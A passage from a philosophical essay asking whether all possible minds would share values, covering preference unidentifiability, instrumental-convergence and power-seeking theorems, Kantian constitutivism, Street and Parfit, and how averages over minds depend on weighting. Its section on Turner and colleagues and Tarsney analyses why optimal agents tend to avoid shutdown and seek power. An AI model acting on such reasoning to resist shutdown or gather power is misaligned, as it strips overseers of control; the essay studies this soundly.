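Their more striking example is a planner that does its job exactly backwards. For any planner $p$, they define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. If we give $-p$ the negative reward function, the two minus signs cancel and $-p(-R) = p(R)$. The pairs $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ therefore produce the same behaviour in every situation. The table shows this for someone who chooses ice cream over a beating.

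| Description | Ice cream | Beating | The planner takes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner with reward $R$ | 1 | −1 | the highest reward | ice cream |
| Anti-rational planner with reward $-R$ | −1 | 1 | the lowest reward | ice cream |

In the second description, she wants to be beaten but always chooses the actions that serve that goal worst. Unlike the reversed planner, this planner behaves exactly like the original. Asking her what she wants doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour, and a perfectly anti-rational planner would give whatever answer serves its reward worst.

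Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't reject the second description for being needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ only requires two minus signs, so the two descriptions are about equally complex.

Some absurd descriptions of her behaviour are among the simplest. In one, she wants nothing and just happens to follow $\pi$. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Both are only slightly longer than a description of $\pi$, and no description that fits her behaviour can be much simpler than $\pi$, because one can calculate $\pi$ from it.

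This result depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign add little length to a program. It is hard to think of an ordinary programming language that fails this test. They also conjecture, with supporting examples but no proof, that the description we would endorse is probably *more* complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how biased she is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of a person has to include many details like this.

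But people do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In a later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and says that an agent's preferences are an interpretation rather than a fact about the world. He compares this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent in order to predict it. Humans have evolved to interpret each other through empathy, which makes one interpretation feel like the only one. Armstrong thinks a superintelligent AI could predict everything people do and still conclude that they are fully rational.

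The commenter Veedrac objected that the theorem is about mathematical descriptions of people, not about people. We could assign numbers to temperatures so that hotter things get lower numbers, and simplicity might not favour either scale, but some things would still be hotter than others. Likewise, whether someone likes something may be a fact about her emotional state, even if her behaviour fits several reward functions. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer wouldn't find any specific set of preferences in us, but that it is enough for us to have preferences by our own interpretation.

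The theorem shows only that behaviour and simplicity don't settle the facts about preferences. Veedrac seems right that it doesn't show there are no such facts. Evidence about what goes on inside a brain or a program might settle them, if we knew which internal states amount to liking something. But the theorem weakens the argument from Davidson's view to a claim about all minds. If everyone we can interpret turns out to want roughly what we want, that may be partly because of the assumptions we used to interpret them. An interpreter with different assumptions could find different preferences in the same creatures.

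### Means that suit many goals

The remaining possibility is that agents with different final goals want the same things as means to those goals. Omohundro's 2008 argument about self-protection and resources was an early version of this view. Thornley traces the claim that only expected utility maximisers avoid exploitation to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which he criticises for overlooking Completeness. Bostrom gave the idea a more general form in 2012. He defined a convergent instrumental value as something that would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values. His claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because it is only about means.

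Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. The left door leads to a room where it can choose between end states A and B, and the right door leads only to end state C. The agent stays in whichever end state it reaches, and its reward depends only on that state. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties negligible. All six rankings of A, B and C are then equally likely. The right door is best only if C ranks first, which happens in two of the six rankings (CAB and CBA). So the left door is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, and if it led to 99 end states instead of two, it would be optimal for 99%.

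Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove much more general results of this kind. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions determine the probabilities of its next state and a reward function assigns a number to each state. They define the agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that leads only to C gives an average of 1/2, while one that leads to a choice between A and B gives 2/3, because the agent can pick whichever has the higher reward.

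Turner and colleagues don't need to assume that rewards are independent, or even random. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. If the end states are worth 10, 4 and 0, there are six ways, and the left door is best in four. If they are worth 1, 0 and 0, there are three distinct ways, and the left door is best in two. A claim holds for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if for every reward function at least as many of its rearrangements favour the claim as go against it.

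Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, only the pattern of states it eventually settles into matters. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another set, in the sense that swapping some states for others turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. If these sets also share no states with the agent's other relevant long-run patterns, then for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the smaller one. In many environments, being switched off puts the agent in a single state it can never leave, while staying on keeps many other end states available. Most reward functions then favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, one of their examples, dying leads only to a "game over" state, so most reward functions favour staying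 alive, even though very few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can tell which state it is in, and perfectly optimal behaviour. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to apply more widely but haven't proved it. They also acknowledge that the theorem predicts where an agent will end up, not how it will get there, and they describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Giving every rearrangement of rewards equal weight is a further assumption, because AI designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random.

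The result also depends on how we divide the world into states. If we counted C as three end states, the left door would be optimal for only two fifths of reward functions, even though the building would be the same. How to weight goals or minds is a separate problem, but any result about "most" goals depends on the answer.

### How much the critics leave standing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how a rational agent would act if its intrinsic desires were chosen at random. He finds some biases in its choices, including towards leaving less to chance and keeping its current desires. But according to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Gallow doesn't think that seeking power is among the goals that agents share. Gallow also warns against making it true by definition that power is useful. If "power" means being able to achieve your ends without incurring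 any costs, then power is useful, but we learn very little from this.

Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is controversial. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because it is about taking the means to goals one has, and an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it. This seems convincing for an agent whose goals fade. It is less clear that the argument covers an agent that deliberately replaces its goal, because the agent still has the old goal when it decides and can foresee that the replacement will serve that goal badly.

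Tarsney examines how much of the convergence idea is true while assuming as little as possible about goals. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and care only about final outcomes, of which there are finitely many. He represents ignorance about what an agent wants with a probability distribution over utility functions. He allows any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and gives zero probability to indifference among all outcomes. He defines power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about.

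If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever it wanted, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Money or energy might have roughly this effect. This result is the closest any of these arguments comes to a universal preference, because every agent of this kind, including the reversed planner, would want the wider range unless it was indifferent between all outcomes.

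Tarsney concedes the proofs are fairly elementary but doesn't think the results are as empty as Gallow's warning suggests. They imply that an agent would accept some loss or a small risk of a bad outcome to gain power that adds to its options without removing any. They also cover familiar examples. A surviving agent can usually bring about whatever would happen if it were dead, by doing nothing, and it can do other things as well. Free information never removes an option either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

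But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank the options in all such choices and still predict what agents with random goals are more likely to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

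Suppose an agent is easy to please and assigns utility 1 to three of the outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while raising the probability of one good outcome gives it only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might assign 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. It gets 1/3 from ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 from raising the probability of its favourite. So we can't say which option most agents would choose unless we know how many of them are easy to please.

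The case for convergence is stronger if an agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser of Tarsney's kind would prefer any other position to absolute power, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. In a world where many agents keep each other in check and pursuing power is dangerous, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

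He also leaves out agents that care about their own actions as well as about outcomes. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power would refuse power even when it was useful, so if such agents were included, there would be no means that all agents are certain to choose. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so agents might still tend to seek power.

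Other critics question the step from what is useful to what agents will pursue. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin says that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and thinks that neither supports the dangerous forms of convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help achieve many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Agents usually have several goals and may not be willing to sacrifice the others for the one that power serves best.

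Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about the strength of a desire for power. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy its rivals, because it may also care somewhat about the people who live in them. An agent could likewise want power to some extent and rarely act on that desire. And wanting power needn't mean wanting others to have less. In an example of Tarsney's, a group of friends orders a pizza, and they are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

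These objections mostly concern whether convergence makes AI dangerous, which requires a strong desire for power and a willingness to harm people to get it. The claim that many goals favour the same means requires much less, and the two-door example supports it if we accept its way of counting goals. But a third of the reward functions in that example favour the right door, and the four rankings that send the agent left disagree about what to do next, since two put A first and two put B first.

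## Arguments that reason leads every agent to the same values

Agents that agree about means can still want opposite ends. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant think that reason can settle ends as well. On their view, an agent that thinks carefully enough about what to do will discover that it is committed to certain values, whatever it wanted at first. If they are right, the reversed planner has not thought carefully enough.

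In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to show that reason leads every agent to the same values, without building those values into her definition of reason. She starts from the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. This ability involves no particular value, and a creature from another planet could have it.

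### Korsgaard's argument

Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, divides Korsgaard's case into three stages. The first concludes that a free agent must act on some principle it gives itself. Korsgaard accepts that this principle could be entirely selfish, so she needs two more stages, one about valuing one's own "humanity" and one about valuing it in others. By humanity she means the capacity to reflect and choose for reasons, so the word covers any mind with that capacity. In outline, the argument runs:

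1. A reflective agent can act only if it takes some impulse to be a reason to act.
2. It can take an impulse to be a reason only if the impulse fits some conception of who it is, which Korsgaard calls a practical identity.
3. Any particular identity is open to question. What gives it authority is the agent's need to have some identity in order to have reasons at all, and this need comes from being a reflective agent.
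4. So the agent must value its own reflective agency.
5. Reasons are public. If an agent's own reflective agency makes its ends count as reasons, the reflective agency of others makes their ends count too.
6. So the agent must value reflective agency in everyone who has it.

Stern illustrates the early steps with a father who has an impulse to buy a toy and treats that impulse as a reason because the toy would make his daughter happy. But he can ask why being a father should govern what he does. He can't answer that it leads him to do good things for his daughter, because those things count as reasons for him only if being a father already matters. He can ask the same question about any other role he appeals to, such as being a husband. Korsgaard thinks his questions end only at his identity as a being who needs reasons, because he couldn't ask them without having that identity.

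For step 5, Korsgaard borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that no one else could in principle understand. She thinks reasons are public in a similar way. In her example, a stranger is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would resent it and would think his tormentor had a reason to stop. He would think this just because he is a person, and you are a person too, so he has to admit that you are giving him a reason to stop.

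The philosopher Barry Stroud raised the worry that arguments like this show only what we have to believe, not what is true. Korsgaard accepts this limitation. She compares value to colour, which we can see only from our own point of view and wouldn't find by opening someone's skull. The limited conclusion would still be enough for a claim about what minds prefer, because if every reflective agent had to value reflective agency, they would all share that value whether or not reflective agency really is valuable.

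### Which steps the critics reject

Step 1 leaves out many minds. The reversed planner never asks whether a plan's score gives it a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks non-human animals, too, act on their desires without this kind of questioning. So the argument applies at most to reflective agents, though a conclusion about them would still be informative if the later steps worked.

Realists about value reject step 2. They think the daughter's happiness is itself a reason to buy the toy, however the buyer sees himself. Korsgaard replies that realists stop asking for reasons at an arbitrary point and can't explain why an agent would feel bound by such facts. Stern mostly grants her this for the sake of argument and objects to step 3 instead.

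His example is a loving son who knows that a different upbringing would have made him a different person. Someone suggests that he become a ruthless trader and stop visiting his sick mother. The son might reasonably see nothing in favour of this, because the reasons for it would appeal to him only if he were no longer a loving son. His identity is contingent, but he has no reason to doubt it, so his questions could end at his identity as a loving son instead of at his identity as a reflective agent.

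Stern thinks the argument does better in a revised version, where the agent values its particular identities because they give it reasons to live by. It therefore values having a life with reasons in it, and so values itself as a rational agent. Stern concludes that this version works on Korsgaard's own terms, provided one accepts her rejection of realism. Even then, it supports the argument only up to step 4.

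Allan Gibbard, another American philosopher, objected to step 4 by asking why he couldn't regard reflective choice as a burden. Korsgaard would answer that an identity he despised couldn't give him reasons. But something can be necessary for having reasons without being valuable for its own sake. A person needs oxygen to deliberate, for example, but values it only as a means.

Stern also tests a simpler argument that Korsgaard finds in Kant: we take things to be good because they matter to us, so we must take ourselves to be valuable. Satan could reason the same way and conclude that his devilish nature is valuable. The revised version might avoid this, because Satan would have to value himself as a rational agent and not as a devil. But he can value his own rational agency and still be devilish to everyone else unless step 5 succeeds.

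Critics have dismissed step 5 more firmly than any other. John Skorupski pointed out that an egoist's reasons aren't private in Wittgenstein's sense. Other people can understand that the egoist has a reason to take the last seat in the lifeboat, and agree that it is a reason *for him*, without thinking that they have any reason to help him get it. Korsgaard has a second argument for the same step, which starts from the idea that being an agent is enough to give someone this kind of value. De Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, finds this argument more promising but concludes that it fails too. He attributes the failure more to her version than to the general approach, so another Kantian might still repair it.

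Gibbard also uses his best-known counterexample against step 5. He imagines an "ideally coherent Caligula" whose only ultimate aim is to make other people suffer, and whose beliefs and plans are all consistent with that aim. This Caligula is a harder case for Korsgaard than the reversed planner because he can reflect. He can ask whether his impulse to torture someone is a reason to do it, find that the impulse fits his idea of who he is, and value the capacity for choice that lets him act on it. He knows that his victims have reasons to escape, and he uses this knowledge to catch them.

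Korsgaard would say that if Caligula hears a victim's plea as words rather than noise, he has already acknowledged her as a person. That may be so, but he can acknowledge that she is a person who wants the pain to stop without giving her wish any weight. He might also hate being tortured without resenting it. He could regard a rival who tortured him as an obstacle rather than as someone who has ignored a reason to stop.

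### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) challenges constitutivism, the strategy of deriving values from what agency involves. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that nothing counts as an agent unless it has some particular aim or commitment. He then imagines a "shmagent", which does something very much like acting but lacks that aim or commitment. If a constitutivist tells the shmagent that it isn't really performing actions, it can answer that it is happy to perform shmactions. So even if steps 1 to 6 correctly described agency, we would still need a reason to be agents. Enoch's objection is therefore to a further assumption the argument needs, that the requirements of agency are binding.

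Constitutivists usually reply that agency is inescapable. Luca Ferrero, for example, argues that agency differs from games such as chess. Someone can decide not to play chess, but only an agent can decide whether to be an agent or ask for a reason to be one. Korsgaard admits that a sceptic could give up agency, but says the sceptic would then live in a world with no reasons to do anything. Enoch has answered that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. Someone forced to play chess for the rest of her life might still have no reason to care about checkmate.

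The reply from inescapability may work for a human reader who is already deliberating, but it is much weaker as a claim about all minds. A mind could be a shmagent from the start and never ask whether to become something else. A constitutivist could say that such a mind has no real reasons and performs no real actions, but it can still have preferences in the sense that matters here, so it can still be a counterexample.

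### Smith and Parfit on convergence

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith analyses what it means to have a reason, rather than trying to derive a particular value from agency. He says that someone has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no relevant false ones, and she has deliberated correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified. According to Smith, when people argue about reasons, they assume that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.

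Smith claims both that our concept of a reason presupposes convergence and that convergence would really happen. The first claim could be true and the second false, in which case there would be no reasons of the kind we talk about. Smith supports the second by pointing out that moral arguments often bring people to agree.

Caligula is a counterexample to the second claim. He has only one aim, so the demand for coherence can't change him. Someone who cares about her family, her work and strangers in need, by contrast, may have to revise some of these concerns to fit them together. If anything, the demand for coherence seems to favour agents with a single goal.

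Smith discusses a similar figure, a successful criminal who thinks he has a reason to get rich no matter how much it harms others. Smith calls him intellectually arrogant because he doesn't take seriously the fact that nearly everyone else disagrees with him. That complaint is fair if the criminal claims to know what all rational people would want, but not if he only reports what *he* wants after reflection. It also depends on the population, since a humane person would look arrogant by the same standard if most people were Caligulas.

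Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), holds that there are truths about what we have reason to want, and that these don't depend on what anyone actually wants. Deep moral disagreement is a problem for this view. Parfit's main response, as Baumann describes it in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (2018), is to argue that the best versions of Kantian ethics, consequentialism and contractualism agree. (Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and contractualists judge them by principles that people could accept or couldn't reasonably reject.) Parfit also thought that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

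Parfit hoped that people's beliefs about what matters would converge, but people could agree that something matters and still not be moved by it. His hope also depends on what counts as a distorting influence. Fatigue and self-interest are natural candidates, but if enjoying cruelty counts as one just because it leads people to the wrong conclusions, convergence is guaranteed by definition. Even if three ethical theories do agree, human beings developed all of them, so it is hard to know what their agreement implies for non-human minds.

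### Coherent eccentrics

Parfit thought some preferences were irrational even if they were consistent. His example is a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, such as that pain hurts less then.

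Sharon Street defends this man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that people like him and the coherent Caligula, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, look much less obviously mistaken once we imagine them in detail. It is hard to say what happens when Tuesday arrives. If, at midnight on Monday, the man starts to care about his pain, his earlier and later selves would be in conflict, with the earlier ones scheming to make the Tuesday self suffer. Street points this out, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains it in reply to her.

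That looks like a defect, though the defect might be in how his preferences fit together over time and not in his attitude to Tuesdays. The conflict disappears if he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday, but then it is less clear that he is in agony. Korsgaard thinks pain is painful because we have an urge to fight the sensation, and he has no such urge on that day. So the example seems less absurd on this reading, but it is also weaker evidence that someone could be rationally indifferent to agony.

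More broadly, Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on its own evaluative starting points, so what matters to it is contingent. She therefore rejects step 5, since nothing in reasoning as such commits Caligula to caring about his victims. She also denies Smith's convergence and Parfit's independent truths. According to a commenter on a post by the philosophy blogger exapologist (2013), she responds to people who find this hard to believe about Caligula partly by suggesting that we separate *moral* reasons from reasons overall. We can then sincerely say that Caligula is behaving immorally without claiming that he has most reason, all things considered, to stop.

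These examples are imaginary, and our reactions to them may reflect more about us than about Caligula. But Street's argument only requires that one coherent eccentric be possible. A defender of convergence would have to find an incoherence in Caligula's values that Caligula himself would recognise, and nobody has yet produced a widely accepted one.

### Intelligent bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once it was about as intelligent as a human. In his account, social instincts make the animal enjoy company and feel some sympathy. As its memory improves, it feels dissatisfied when it recalls times when a brief desire such as hunger overcame its more lasting social instincts. Language then lets the community express its wishes, and habit strengthens the animal's tendency to obey them.

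But Darwin thought that different consciences could approve of different acts. He wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected in 1872 that a superior bee would surely want a gentler way of controlling the population. Darwin replied in a later edition that human societies had often dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls, so he doubted that the bee's solution would be gentler.

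Sidgwick's bee has, in effect, reasoned its way to better values. If it hopes for a gentler solution because it already feels sympathy for its brothers, Sidgwick and Darwin disagree about how far the bee's instincts extend. Sidgwick would need a stronger argument to show that reasoning alone would change its mind. Darwin also noted that animals direct their social feelings only towards members of their own group. An intelligent bee could therefore have a vivid sense of duty to its hive but no concern for other hives, let alone the concern for every rational being that step 6 requires.

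The bees are a challenge to anyone who infers shared values from shared intelligence. They would share only the form of our conscience, a feeling that they ought to follow some impulses over others. Korsgaard could accept much of this. She thinks that alien scientists would share our most general ideas of the good and the right, because they must already have asked themselves what they ought to believe, but that they might give those ideas different content.

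### What agents should value and what they would value

"All agents should value X" is a claim about reasons or values, and "all agents would come to value X" is a prediction. Neither follows from the other. Even if there are truths about what matters, a mind might never discover them, or might discover them and not care. All minds might also come to value something because similar pressures shaped them, even if it isn't true that they should value it.

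Only the prediction is a claim about preferences. Korsgaard's argument bears on it indirectly, because even if agents are committed to valuing one another, most of them might never notice. Similarly, an agent could accept Parfit's independent truths and be unmoved by them without being confused about the facts. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even knowing mind-independent truths about what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. Smith defines reasons by what fully rational people would want, which connects reasons with desires more closely, but his definition relies on those people's desires converging.

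*Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (Wei Dai, 2014) lists a range of possibilities that make these views easier to compare. Dai is unsure which one is true. The third column places the philosophers only roughly, since none of them wrote with this list in mind.

| Dai's alternative | How far shared values would extend | Views that come close |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what to prefer, and advanced species tend to discover them | Most intelligent beings in the multiverse | Smith, if his convergence covers non-human minds |
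| 2. There are facts about what to value, but they motivate only part of each mind | Most intelligent beings share moral values, alongside others of their own | Korsgaard and Parfit, if most agents respond to these reasons imperfectly |
| 3. There are only facts about how to turn emotions and drives into preferences | As far as the emotions and drives happen to be similar | Street |
| 4. No such facts exist, but each person's reflection leads to a stable result | Guaranteed only within a single person | Some readings of Street |
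| 5. Reflection can lead the same person to different results | Not even one person, unless she is already rational | None of those above |
| 6. There are no facts even about what is rational | No guarantee for anyone | None of those above |

Even the first alternative allows for occasional agents that want only paperclips, which Dai says are a minor presence or tend to be taken over by more sophisticated minds. A takeover would make shared values more common without changing what any paperclip maximiser wants. The alternative is also a claim about the intelligent beings that actually exist in the multiverse, so it could be true even if most *possible* minds wanted something else. Dai deliberately leaves out cases where beings merge their preferences through a bargain, since agents can agree on a common policy while still valuing different things.

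Dai places Yudkowsky at the third or perhaps the fourth alternative. According to Dai, Yudkowsky says that there are facts about what every intelligence should value, but that only humans are likely to discover them and be motivated by them. Dai finds this use of "should" counterintuitive. With "should" used this way, someone could agree that every mind should value human happiness and still expect almost no non-human mind to do so.

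A commenter suggested adding the possibility that nothing is valuable to all intelligent beings, but that humans would mostly agree if they were consistent. Another replied that this was a subdivision of the fourth and fifth alternatives. The subdivision matters for claims about a peer group because, if it held, "we would all want this on reflection" would be true of humans but not of minds in general.

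### What could count as evidence

People in very different societies agree about a good deal. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists widespread judgements, such as that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay kindness. She then reverses each one. A creature that thought it had reason to harm its children or walk off cliffs would leave few descendants, so natural selection would tend to produce the judgements on her first list whether or not they were true.

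Street thinks evolution influenced these judgements indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies to feel that something is called for, which our ancestors had long before they could put them into words. Chimpanzees seem to have some of these tendencies, including a pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food. She grants that culture and rational reflection also influenced what people value, and that her evolutionary account is partly speculative.

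This makes human agreement weak evidence about other minds. Suppose we want to know whether reason leads every intelligent being to care about its children. If it does, the probability that humans care about theirs might be 95%, but it might also be 95% if evolution is the whole explanation. Seeing that humans care then shouldn't change our view. Eight billion people also don't give us eight billion independent tests, because they share ancestors and have influenced one another's cultures.

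In the discussion of Dai's post, one reader asked how evolution could have revealed facts about values, if there are any. Another answered that it revealed them in the same way as physical facts. The analogy seems weak. An animal that misjudges the distance to a cliff edge may fall, so accurate perception helps to explain why animals survive and have descendants. Caring about one's children also helps, but it helps just as much if there is no independent fact that one should care about them. Street argues that this simpler explanation, which needs no independent facts about values, is also the better one scientifically.

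Cases where reflection leads people away from what selection favours are more informative. For example, some people conclude that a distant stranger's suffering matters as much as their own child's. It would be interesting if careful thinkers from unrelated traditions kept reaching this view, though they all started with human sympathy and might only be extending it. Dai's fifth alternative suggests another test, in which researchers give large groups of people the same moral arguments in different random orders. If people's considered views depended on the order even after long reflection, that would count against convergence among humans, and convergence would be hard to expect among minds that differ much more than humans do.

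Better evidence would come from minds with separate origins and different starting values. If intelligent bees and intelligent octopuses both reasoned their way to concern for strangers, against their instincts, shared ancestry would be a poor explanation. We would still have to rule out that both needed that concern to cooperate or survive. Today's language models don't test this cleanly, because their developers train them on human writing and then adjust them to give answers people approve of.

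## Why an average over possible minds depends on how they are weighted

None of the arguments so far has identified an outcome that every possible mind prefers to some alternative. But a claim about most minds, or about what minds want on average, can be true despite exceptions. The reversed planner and the coherent Caligula might be rare exceptions among minds that mostly tend to have the opposite preferences.

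### Opposite preferences cancel

In a group with one mind for each of the six rankings of A, B and C, each mind gives 2 points to the outcome it ranks first, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. A gets 2 points each from ABC and ACB and 1 each from BAC and CAB, for a total of 6. B and C also get 6, so the group is indifferent between the three outcomes although none of its members is.

If we remove the mind with the ranking CBA, the totals become 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so the group prefers A to B and B to C. This result reflects only which mind we left out, rather than what minds tend to want. ABC and CBA together give every outcome 2 points, so they cancel. Without CBA, nothing cancels ABC, and the group's ranking becomes ABC. If we had removed BAC instead, the totals would have been 5 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, and the group's ranking would have been CAB.

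Utility functions cancel in the same way. Suppose that for every possible mind with utility function $u$ there is another with $-u$, and that all the utilities are already on a common scale. If $w(u)$ is the weight of the minds with utility function $u$, each pair of opposites adds

$$w(u)\,u + w(-u)\,(-u) = [w(u) - w(-u)]\,u$$

to the weighted sum. If opposites have equal weights, every pair adds zero. Any preference that "minds on average" have must therefore come from differences in weight between opposites. "Most minds" does no better. With equal weights for opposites, the minds that prefer X to Y have exactly the same total weight as the minds that prefer Y to X. This applies only to final preferences, since opposites can agree about means, as they often do in the two-door example.

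The No Free Lunch theorems are a similar result in computer science. As Gyges explains in *Counting Arguments and AI*, they state that any two algorithms perform equally well when we average over all possible problems. Some algorithms are still much better than others at the problems people have, because those problems resemble one another and aren't a random sample of all possible problems.

### Equal weights

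An average over countably infinitely many minds cannot be impartial in the obvious way, by giving every mind the same weight. The weights must add up to 100%, but equal weights add up to infinity if each is positive, however small, and to zero if each is zero.

We could instead put the minds in a numbered list, work out what share of the first N prefer A to B, and see where that share settles as N grows, but the result depends on the order of the list. If minds that prefer A alternate with minds that prefer B, the share approaches a half. If we rearrange the same minds, still listing each exactly once, so that every two that prefer A are followed by one that prefers B, the share approaches two thirds.

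If we limit the size of the minds, there are only finitely many to average over. Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Scheming AIs* that the space of goals seems to need a measure and not just a count, but that a neural network on a real computer has only finitely many possible parameter settings. We still have to decide whether to give equal weight to every program, every utility function or every ranking. These weightings differ because, for example, a thousand programs might produce one ranking while a single program produces another.

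*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If someone draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draws a random chord of the circle, how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there, it is 1/2.
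- If we pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, it is 1/4.

Each method of choosing a chord gives equal weight to something different, so the question has no answer until somebody says how the chord is chosen. A question about a random mind likewise has no answer until somebody says how the mind is chosen.

### Simplicity weights

Another approach gives more weight to simpler goals. Suppose for simplicity that all the minds have the same planner and differ only in their goals. Let $K(u)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function $u$. The weight of $u$ is then $2^{-K(u)}$. A goal whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets a weight of about one in a million, and each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, even with infinitely many goals.

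The length of a program depends on the programming language, which theorists represent as a *reference machine*, a universal computer that runs the programs. The choice of language matters a great deal when comparing $u$ with its opposite, $-u$. Adding the minus sign from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument takes only a few bits and turns a program for either one into a program for the other. If it takes $c$ bits, the lengths of their shortest programs, $K(u)$ and $K(-u)$, differ by at most $c$.

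Here is what could happen to one pair of opposites in three languages.

| Language | Program for $u$ | Program for $-u$ | What the pair adds to the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a short built-in command for $u$ | 20 bits | 21 bits | $2^{-21}u$ |
| It has a short built-in command for $-u$ | 21 bits | 20 bits | $-2^{-21}u$ |
| Every program for a goal starts with a bit for its sign | 21 bits | 21 bits | 0 |

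The average mind favours $u$ in the first language, opposes it in the second and is indifferent in the third. The two programs always have similar lengths, but their weights can differ greatly. A difference of one bit leaves half of the larger weight after cancellation, while a difference of ten bits makes one weight 1,024 times the other, so almost none of the larger weight cancels. In both cases, whether the remainder favours or opposes $u$ can depend on which commands the language's designer made short.

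A theorem limits how much the choice of language can affect which goals count as simpler. Changing the language changes the length of a goal's shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter that translates one language into the other. So if one goal needs a million more bits than another, no language with a short interpreter will reverse their order. But the average depends on comparisons between a goal and its reversal, whose shortest programs are always close in length, so the choice of language can still change which of the two is simpler.

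The constant does little harm when we use simplicity to predict something. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that changing the language changes the bound on such a predictor's total number of errors by only a constant. The predictor can correct a bad choice of weights as data comes in, but an average over possible minds has no incoming data to correct it.

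Leike and Hutter studied a related average, the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence. An agent's score, from 0 to 1, is based on the reward it would get in every computable environment, with more weight for simpler environments. The idealised agent AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

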